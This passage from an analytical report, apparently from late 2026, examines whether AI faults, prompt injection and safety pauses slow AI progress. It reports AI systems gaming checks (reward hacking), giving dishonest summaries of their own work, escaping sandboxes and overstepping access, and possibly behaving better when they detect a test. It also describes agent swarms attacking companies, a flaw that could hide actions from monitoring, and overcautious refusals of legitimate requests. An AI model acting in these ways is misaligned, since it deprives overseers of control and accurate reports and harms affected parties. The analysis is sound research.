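Rates from different tests don't form a single trend. Claude Opus 4.5's rate is 4.7% in this table and 0.5% in the competition, probably in large part because the competition counted every weak attempt by a beginner. The last four rows come from the same test and show a wide gap between companies. Anthropic cut its rate by more than half between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, while OpenAI's barely fell, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

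Safeguards outside the model can matter more than the model itself. VentureBeat reports that 31.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded without safeguards, compared with 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser test scenarios.

A score of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent meets, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. Dziemian and colleagues also point out that new attacks have beaten older defences with reported failure rates of zero. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, claims successful attacks on frontier models from every provider.

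OpenAI's latest result is hard to compare with any of these because it comes from a different test than the one in the table. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), the company reported in October that GPT-6 Sol withstood 97.13% of injections planted in outside material, which means almost 3% worked.

### Why a rate of 1% may not be enough

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

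1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each prompt injection attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. At 0.2%, the rate for Claude Opus 5, the chance is still 18%, and it reaches 50% after about 350 attempts, which an attacker can easily make with an automated tool. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* calls a 1% attack success rate, which Anthropic measured with an adaptive attacker, a meaningful risk.

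The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones are not. From a rate of 4.7% per attempt, it predicts a 99% chance that at least one of 100 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds, but the measured figure was 63%. For Opus 5, it predicts 3.0% within 15 attempts, and the measured figure was 2.0%. Some targets seem to resist nearly every attack, while others fail after a few attempts. The formula therefore overstates the danger to a typical target, and an attacker does better by looking for weak targets than by persisting with a strong one.

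An attacker can also spread attempts over many victims. If one message reaches a million assistants and works on 0.2% of them, it succeeds 2,000 times. But most emails and web pages contain no attack, so an ordinary user's risk on any given task is far below the rates in the table.

### What the defences cost

The first defence is training. OpenAI built an automated attacker that proposes an injection, tests it on a simulated agent and revises it based on the response. The company then retrains the agent against the attacks that worked. A stronger base model makes a stronger automated attacker, so this defence should improve as models do.

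More training data does not always help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology used two automated tools to attack the same small model, then retrained it separately on each tool's successful attacks. One tool found 7,132 attacks and the other 4,282. Attacks succeeded in up to 47.5% of later tests on the model trained on the larger collection, compared with up to 27.5% for the model trained on the smaller one.

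The researchers think the more productive tool mainly found rewordings of the same few attacks. The test was small, with 40 tasks chosen because they were known weak spots, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups.

Training can also teach an agent to give up whenever something looks suspicious, which stops the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished. The researchers tried to avoid this by rewarding their attack tool for finding new kinds of attack and training the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. The resulting agent completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% for the original, so in this case the security training did not make the agent less useful. Persistent attackers still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

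Filters, the second defence, scan incoming material and remove whatever looks like an attack. They are simple to add, but they can remove information that the user needs. In the same experiments, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than the retrained agent did, but the agent behind the filter finished only 16% of its users' tasks while under attack. In the email example, a filter might delete the whole advertisement, which the user doesn't need. If the planted text were in an email about the contract itself, the user would lose that email.

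The third defence is to limit what an agent may do, and it is the only one that can give a guarantee. David C recommends, for example, that when a model reads something from a stranger, its permissions should drop to the stranger's. The assistant could then read the advertisement but could no longer mark other messages as read. It could still leave the deadline out of its summary.

Developers already use weaker versions of such limits. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes fixed rules, set outside the model, that restrict which web addresses its agent can open or send information to. Google also designed the agent to ask for confirmation before taking actions with serious consequences. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft has developed a system that tracks how information flows through an agent and can block injections with certainty.

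Limiting an agent's powers to guard against prompt injection makes it much less useful. OpenAI advises people to keep its browser agent logged out of websites where possible and to avoid broad requests, such as asking it to handle all their email. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in asking users to confirm actions, which is that people tire of constant requests and pay less attention to what they approve. Prompt injection is therefore partly solved for narrow agents, but it remains unsolved for general assistants that can read everything and take any action.

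### Does repair work take effort from research?

Defending against prompt injection clearly takes some resources away from work on new abilities. OpenAI's automated attacker, for example, needs researchers to build it and computing power to run it. But no developer seems to publish what share of its research budget goes to such defenses, so outsiders can't tell whether that share is rising. Some of this work can also make agents better at ordinary tasks, for example by teaching them to stick to the user's request.

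Anthropic is the clearest example of diverted effort. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the company is moving dozens of employees from developing new models to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards, and has postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a precaution and said no incident had caused it. The stated aims are to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to raise standards of alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developer intends.

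Anthropic's delay before training a model supports the premise that safety work can delay research. It is poor evidence that accumulated faults force developers to stop, because Anthropic chose the delay and had not first tried and failed to repair a model.

### Do faults keep products off the market?

Many companies have deployed agents despite the risk of prompt injection. *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (Tech Times, 2026) reports on a review of 100 agents in production, of which only 11% withstood a single hostile document. The review could not include agents that companies never deployed because of security worries, which are the ones that matter for estimating lost revenue.

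Restrictions on deployed models can also loosen quickly. Anthropic sells its most capable model in two versions. Claude Fable has filters that block risky requests in cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos has fewer filters and is available only to approved organisations. These filters guard against misuse by customers, not prompt injection, but they reduce revenue in the same way. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier. The company says protection is as strong as before. An older model answers blocked requests, so customers get a weaker answer instead of none.

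Lost revenue would slow research mainly by reducing what developers can spend on chips, and the loss would have to be very large to change the trend. Suppose security fears permanently cut developers' spending on computing power by 10%. If their computing power otherwise grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales do, the cut sets them back by about six weeks, after which growth continues at the old rate. A permanent 50% cut sets them back by nine months. To lower the growth rate itself, faults would have to cost developers a larger share of their revenue each year.

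Unsolved problems such as prompt injection don't seem to be slowing progress. As long as chips are as scarce as their rising rental prices suggest, problems that put off some customers mostly free up capacity for others. These problems would matter more if supply caught up with demand, because developers would then need revenue from the cautious customers to justify the next round of spending.

### Use inside the laboratories

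AI research is less exposed to prompt injection than most kinds of work. A company's coding agents mostly take instructions from employees and read the company's own code, so outsiders have few places to plant malicious instructions. Models also resist attacks best when coding. VentureBeat notes that Claude Opus 4.6, which was often compromised when operating a computer, withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

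METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's pace of progress has nearly doubled since October 2025. Prompt injection remained unsolved during that time, so it did not prevent the speedup, whatever caused it.

Research agents inside laboratories do reach public websites, however, where an outsider could plant text for them to read. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server through a software flaw or worked around limits on its access to data. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world effects, and they involved Claude overstepping on its own rather than obeying an outsider. But one successful attack that exposed a model's weights might lead a company to restrict all its agents, and average attack success rates are a poor guide to the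 chance of that.

### Do faults pile up?

Developers have been quickly reducing how often known faults occur, at least at Anthropic, which publishes the most figures. Two kinds of fault besides prompt injection are useful for testing the absorption view because they have persisted through several generations of models.

Two unsolved problems are false statements and reward hacking. Models sometimes say untrue things, including about their own work. In reward hacking, a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Reinforcement learning encourages this because a model earns its reward by passing a check. For example, a coding agent might change a test so that its faulty program passes.

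The closest recent measurements of reward hacking come from tests in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandboxes and gave its models more than 1,800 tasks. The models could solve most of these only by escaping the sandbox, so an honest agent would have to give up on them. The table gives the failure rates for all three faults.

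| Fault | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Dishonest summaries of its own code | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Claude Fable 5: 4.6% |
| Use of files or passwords outside the sandbox | Claude Mythos 5: 39% | Claude Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

The first row comes from Schneier, the second from Digital Applied and the third from Help Net Security. The sandbox result also gives a rough idea of how long a repair takes. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and about three and a half months later, in late September, the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 was down twelvefold to 3.3%. A separate Anthropic evaluation, which Exame describes, found a similar fall in unauthorised use, from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models.

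Part of this improvement may be an illusion. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. The dishonesty figures also compare models of different sizes, so they don't isolate the effect of any fix.

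Improvements on one safety problem can also coincide with new faults elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But when it worked as an agent without the usual safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 risk report, citing incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

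Total harm can still grow as people use agents more and give them new powers, so users could reasonably feel that problems are piling up even while each model is safer per task than the last. The absorption view predicts that developers will fall behind on fixes, but Anthropic has not, judging by the rates it publishes. OpenAI's flat results on the IPI benchmark fit the prediction better, although GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer OpenAI's newest model.

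### Self-driving cars and the web

Supporters of the absorption view can point to self-driving cars. Google started its project in 2009, and prototypes soon handled ordinary roads well, but its successor, Waymo, did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020. Most of the work in between concerned rare situations, because a car that fails once in a thousand trips still needs a driver. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever compared language models to self-driving cars, and thought they too might appear to do everything long before anyone could rely on them.

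The web's history shows that an industry can expand for a long time without fixing a known and serious flaw. David C recounts that security researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites and few of them had protection. It took a decade of break-ins and leaks before better defaults made the attack rare, and the web grew enormously during those years. But David C expects a similar wave of breaches if developers build AI into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

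The precedents differ mainly in how much harm a failure does and who bears it. A car crash can kill someone, and the carmaker gets the blame. A leaked database mostly hurt the website's customers, so its owner could keep growing. A bank that lets an AI agent make payments is closer to the carmaker, while a programmer whose agent writes a faulty function can usually run the tests and try again. AI research consists largely of work like the programmer's, so rare failures should delay it less than they delay the use of agents in banking or medicine.

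Neither precedent matches prompt injection exactly. Attackers redesign their messages to defeat AI systems, but no one redesigns roads to defeat cars. Websites had a complete fix available long before most of them used it, whereas AI developers don't have one for prompt injection.

### Are reliability and continual learning missing research results?

Some critics go further and argue that today's faults come from gaps in the underlying science, especially in reliability and continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. They think larger models and more data will not close these gaps, so progress will have to wait for discoveries that nobody can schedule.

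Small error rates compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task without an error only 37% of the time. Agents also have much shorter time horizons, measured by how long tasks take humans, when they must succeed more often. METR's results put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more for a 50% success rate, but only about 3 hours for 80%.

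Whether high reliability needs a separate discovery depends on how failures arise. In the simplest model, the risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task. A 50% horizon of 16 hours then implies 99.9% reliability only on tasks of about 80 seconds. But each doubling of the horizon halves the risk per minute, so reliability improves with ordinary progress. Reaching 99.9% on hour-long tasks would take between five and six more doublings, or about two years at METR's estimated pace since 2023 and just over three at its estimated long-run pace. This is probably too optimistic, because the simple model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and Mythos Preview's was at most a fifth as long.

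Results from recent models partly answer the critics. According to Anthropic, as reported in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a working prototype of an operating system. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes METR as saying that the same model solves a clear majority of a set of internal research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. Agents would be unlikely to manage this if they made errors at a constant rate and never corrected them. They seem to complete long tasks by finding and fixing many of their own mistakes, so the calculation that requires 100 perfect steps is too pessimistic.

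The reply on continual learning is weaker. A model can keep notes and reread them, but its weights stay fixed, so it doesn't build up skill at a particular job as an employee would. Developers compensate by releasing new versions often. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced version 5.2 on 9 November, just over two months after version 5.1 and five months after version 5. Retraining can keep a model's general knowledge and skills up to date, but it will not teach the model how a particular hospital or law firm works unless someone collects experience from that workplace and trains the model on it.

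The successes also come mostly from work that a computer can check, and a simple test shows whether an operating system starts. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step forward but limited that judgement to "verifiable tasks". In Anthropic's biology trials, where experts had to judge the model's research plans, the system card that Zvi quotes reports "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and mistook minor variations on existing work for new ideas. An agent can't correct these errors by running a test, and the people supervising it may not notice them either.

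## How much did the incidents and pauses of 2026 slow development?

On a simple estimate, the pauses of 2026 set OpenAI back about one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic's current delay will set it back about two. Either loss would be too small to see on the index, whose scores have an error of about 3 points either way. Pauses alone would slow progress from 15 points a year to the earlier rate of 8 only if all the leading developers stopped for about 24 weeks of the year.

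### What the developers stopped

| Date | Developer | What it stopped or delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Not clear |
| Summer | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
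| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks |

OpenAI's August pause followed an incident in July. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026) reports that during a cybersecurity test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI used the two-week pause to strengthen security, isolation and monitoring, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

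Some of Anthropic's Claude models also hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

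OpenAI's wider pause in September began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is hard to reconcile with that start date.

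During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and barred frontier training from accessing the internet. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

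### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, as Zvi reported. A day later it released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that scored one point below the existing GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Reuters had reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was planned for October, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer for a better Astra.

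GPT-6.2 Astra is a clear improvement on its predecessor by most published measures. It scores 62 on a later version of the Artificial Analysis index, compared with about 57 for its predecessor, and costs $4.00 per task, down from $6.24, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a gain of 5.2 points on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost, and 9 points on a test of scientific work. Astra is also OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

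Benchmarks may overstate how good GPT-6.2 Astra is. Zvi found it more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. OpenAI also lost ground to its rivals. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and Claude Fable 5.2 still leads GPT-6.2 Astra there by 65 to 62.

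### The estimated loss

The simplest estimate multiplies the time lost by the current rate of progress. The last column below shows how much shorter the 50% time horizon would be than if the developer had never stopped, assuming the horizon doubles every 131 days.

| Delay | Days | ECI points, at 15 a year | Shortfall in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 14 | 0.6 | 7% |
| OpenAI, September | 11 | 0.5 | 6% |
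| Anthropic, November to January | 42 | 1.7 | 20% |

These figures may be too high, because they assume that a company makes no progress during a pause. OpenAI's August pause covered only one kind of training. Anthropic is continuing with smaller research projects, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. It can use the chips it set aside for pretraining on other work, and a run that starts six weeks late can include six more weeks of improvements to data and methods.

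However, Anthropic may lose more progress than the average developer from a delay of the same length. If the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic carries over to the public index, six weeks of progress is about 3.3 points.

The estimate also leaves out work that will never happen because the people who would have done it have been reassigned. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of employees to safety and security and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the latest group comes from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, which do most to advance the frontier.

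New safeguards can slow research too. Anthropic now checks the effects of significant new algorithms on safety and monitoring before using them in training, and OpenAI's frontier models must train without the internet. If such changes slowed research by 5%, they would reduce progress by about 0.75 points every year they remained in place, which is more than the one-time loss from OpenAI's August pause.

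So far the index shows no sign that the incidents or pauses slowed development. The latest record came after OpenAI's pauses and was still above the post-2024 trend. It does not reflect Anthropic's delay, which will affect models released in 2027.

### Forced delays and chosen ones

OpenAI's stoppages are the better test of the absorption view because faults caused them. The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which was nearly ready to sell when OpenAI judged that it behaved too badly to release.

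OpenAI's pauses last summer are also the best evidence that faults can slow research itself, which prompt injection has not visibly done. The safeguards that OpenAI added in August did not prevent the September incident. In the 80 days between the Hugging Face attack and 1 October, the company paused some part of its frontier training for 25 days, nearly a third of the time. If that had continued and each pause had stopped all progress, OpenAI's rate of progress would have fallen from 15 points a year to about 10. But the second repair took only 11 days, and OpenAI does not seem to have paused again by early December.

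Anthropic could have started the run in November but chose to delay it as a precaution, and Dario Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. The company also has good reason to be careful, since it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Outsiders can't confirm the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something, but an ordinary schedule slip would look much the same from outside.

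### Amodei's case for pacing

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He did not call for a halt, and wrote that progress "will still seem fast". He had changed his mind because AI systems had started to help build their successors, and because the Hugging Face attack suggested what a more capable swarm of agents might do. He thought such a swarm could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months.

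In 2023 the Anthropic co-founder saw little point in slowing down, because models were too limited for researchers to study problems such as deception or loss of control. He thinks today's models are good enough to learn from. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him arguing that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. All pauses so far have been far shorter than that.

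The essay proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. OpenAI has since suggested using its perplexity scores to measure that rate.

The second part, published on 30 November, sets out what Amodei wants from legislation:

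- Developers would assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally.
- A government agency or a licensed tester would examine models, and regulators could block their training or release.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build a more capable one.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

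Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the waiting period on its own models, with an exemption for safety work. Because the wait applies to every new frontier model, it could affect the rate of progress in a way that a single pause cannot. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 ten weeks apart. With a 14-day wait, a new model can help develop its successor for eight of those weeks. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, it could help for ten days at most. Research would continue with the previous model's help, but the benefit of each new model would arrive about one generation late.

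### Who agreed and who objected

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the first essay, and Altman also promised to admit evaluators. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and Musk's reply was three words long. Before Amodei wrote, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies had signed a letter asking the government to help develop the means to pace automated AI research, according to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress. Fist and Khan warn that slower progress could delay new medicines and other benefits, and favour preparing the option to pace research now without using it yet.

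President Trump rejected the proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's Global Times called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. These objections assume that whoever slows down loses the race. Amodei partly agrees. He calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then get ahead, and he wants tighter controls on chips to protect the American lead.

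Other critics think he asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who says nothing in the second essay would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't judge models one by one, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. Official approval might then make risky development look safe.

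Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for it. In October the press obtained a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have gone to court to stop a model, and it would have had to show an imminent catastrophe, meaning damage above $1 billion or at least 51 people killed or badly hurt. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. The new essay supports much broader powers and leaves states free to go further. Bullock's doubt seems reasonable until Anthropic backs a bill that matches the essay.

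### Few binding limits

No American law seems to limit the pace of frontier development. The accord that the large AI companies signed at the White House in September is only "morally binding". California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, but such state rules mostly concern disclosure, evaluation and incident reports.

The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require companies to report incidents and submit to outside review. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In mid-September the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. A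 rival bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

Even the voluntary promises have been hard to keep in full. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in, but finds that the companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

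### One company's pause and the frontier

When one developer pauses, the frontier slows only if that developer is in the lead, and only until a rival catches up. Suppose all developers improve at the same rate and the leader is *g* weeks ahead of the next. If the leader pauses for *p* weeks, the frontier falls behind its old path by *p* or *g* weeks, whichever is smaller. If a leader that is two weeks ahead pauses for six weeks, the frontier ends up two weeks behind its old path, or about 0.6 points. A six-week pause by a developer more than six weeks behind the leader doesn't slow the frontier.

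In the autumn of 2026, labs kept releasing models while a rival paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause. While Anthropic was holding back its next pretraining run, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Zvi says got remarkably positive feedback. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost a good part of a several-month lead by keeping its Mythos models from general release between February and June.

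The calculation leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. Rivals often learn from the leader's models, so a long pause by the leader could slow them too. But a pause can also encourage rivals to spend more, because it gives them a chance to take the lead.

A joint pause by all the American developers would have a much larger effect. Amodei puts Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind, and if he is right, a joint pause of six weeks would delay the frontier by the full six weeks. The gap may be smaller than he thinks. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile commentary on his proposals, cites one index on which the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released on 4 November, when GPT-6 Astra was two months old.

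## Do capability gains reach real work, and does slow adoption hold progress back?

AI's gains on benchmarks reach real work, but later and in smaller amounts than the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, although their success rate on these tasks doubled between March and October 2026. Outside the labs, AI has raised activity much more than finished output. Slow adoption doesn't seem to have held back progress so far, because AI developers' revenue has grown quickly anyway. It could matter more later in the decade, when each new round of computing power will cost far more than AI companies earn today.

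### Success rates on the laboratories' own tasks

METR's time horizons come from tasks selected for testing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) instead reports how often coding agents succeed at the tasks OpenAI's own researchers give them. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, used an AI classifier to judge the results, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

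Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people still stepped in to help agents at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an 18 November update with the same main title, reports that agents working on their own succeeded at an estimated 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their estimated success rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

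Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The next table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same update, reported in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some rows are broad categories and others narrower tasks, so they may overlap.

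| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models to users | 25% |

Agents are best at monitoring and explaining, and worst at building the systems that other people's work depends on. TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct, so people spend some of the time an agent saves checking its work.

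In October, Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering a single period, for its Gemini 4 Argon model. The model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but that humans remain involved.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks these data discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for failures caused by ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

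He compares these figures with the 80% horizons implied by the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming the usual five points per doubling. The implied horizon is roughly 6 hours for Google, 41 times its figure, and 9 hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure. He also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts, and concludes that the gap is widening.

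The pace of practical progress depends less on the size of the gap than on whether it is widening. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons double every 131 days, the rate on METR's tasks since 2023, agents would reach a given horizon on OpenAI's tasks about 22 months after reaching it on METR's. Practical progress would be just as fast if that delay stayed constant. If the gap keeps growing, practical progress is slower than progress on the benchmarks, and the speed-up since 2024 may be smaller than it looks.

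### How much of the gap is real

Part of the gap comes from how human times are measured. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's horizon, timed people who knew the field but had no context for the particular task. An engineer might fix a fault in their own program in ten minutes, while an equally skilled outsider could spend an hour finding the right file. METR's method would record close to an hour, and an estimate based on OpenAI's own staff would be closer to ten minutes.

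Naam acknowledges this, and says the expected difference was as much as tenfold. Adjusting for the full tenfold leaves a three- to fourfold gap, or about seven to nine months of progress at 131 days per doubling. But tenfold was the top of the range, so the remaining gap is probably larger.

Errors in OpenAI's time estimates would exaggerate the gap too. If a task labelled as ten minutes takes three hours, an agent that fails it is recorded as failing a short task. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to such errors because it allows only one failure in five. Impossible requests have a similar effect. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the others to succeed at 80% overall.

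The rest of the gap probably reflects a real weakness. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that benchmark tasks are usually self-contained and easy to check. In a workplace, tasks depend on one another, goals change, and people may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

METR's *Notes* measure this problem directly on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written code changes that passed the benchmark's tests. An agent that passes the tests 80% of the time would therefore write acceptable code only about 40% of the time.

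### Is the gap widening?

OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of Naam's claim about growth. To estimate a horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person would need, and *b* is how sharply success falls each time the task doubles in length. OpenAI gives success rates for two ranges of task length, which is just enough to draw one curve for March and another for October. The calculation below treats all tasks in a range as having its middle length on a logarithmic scale, about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes.

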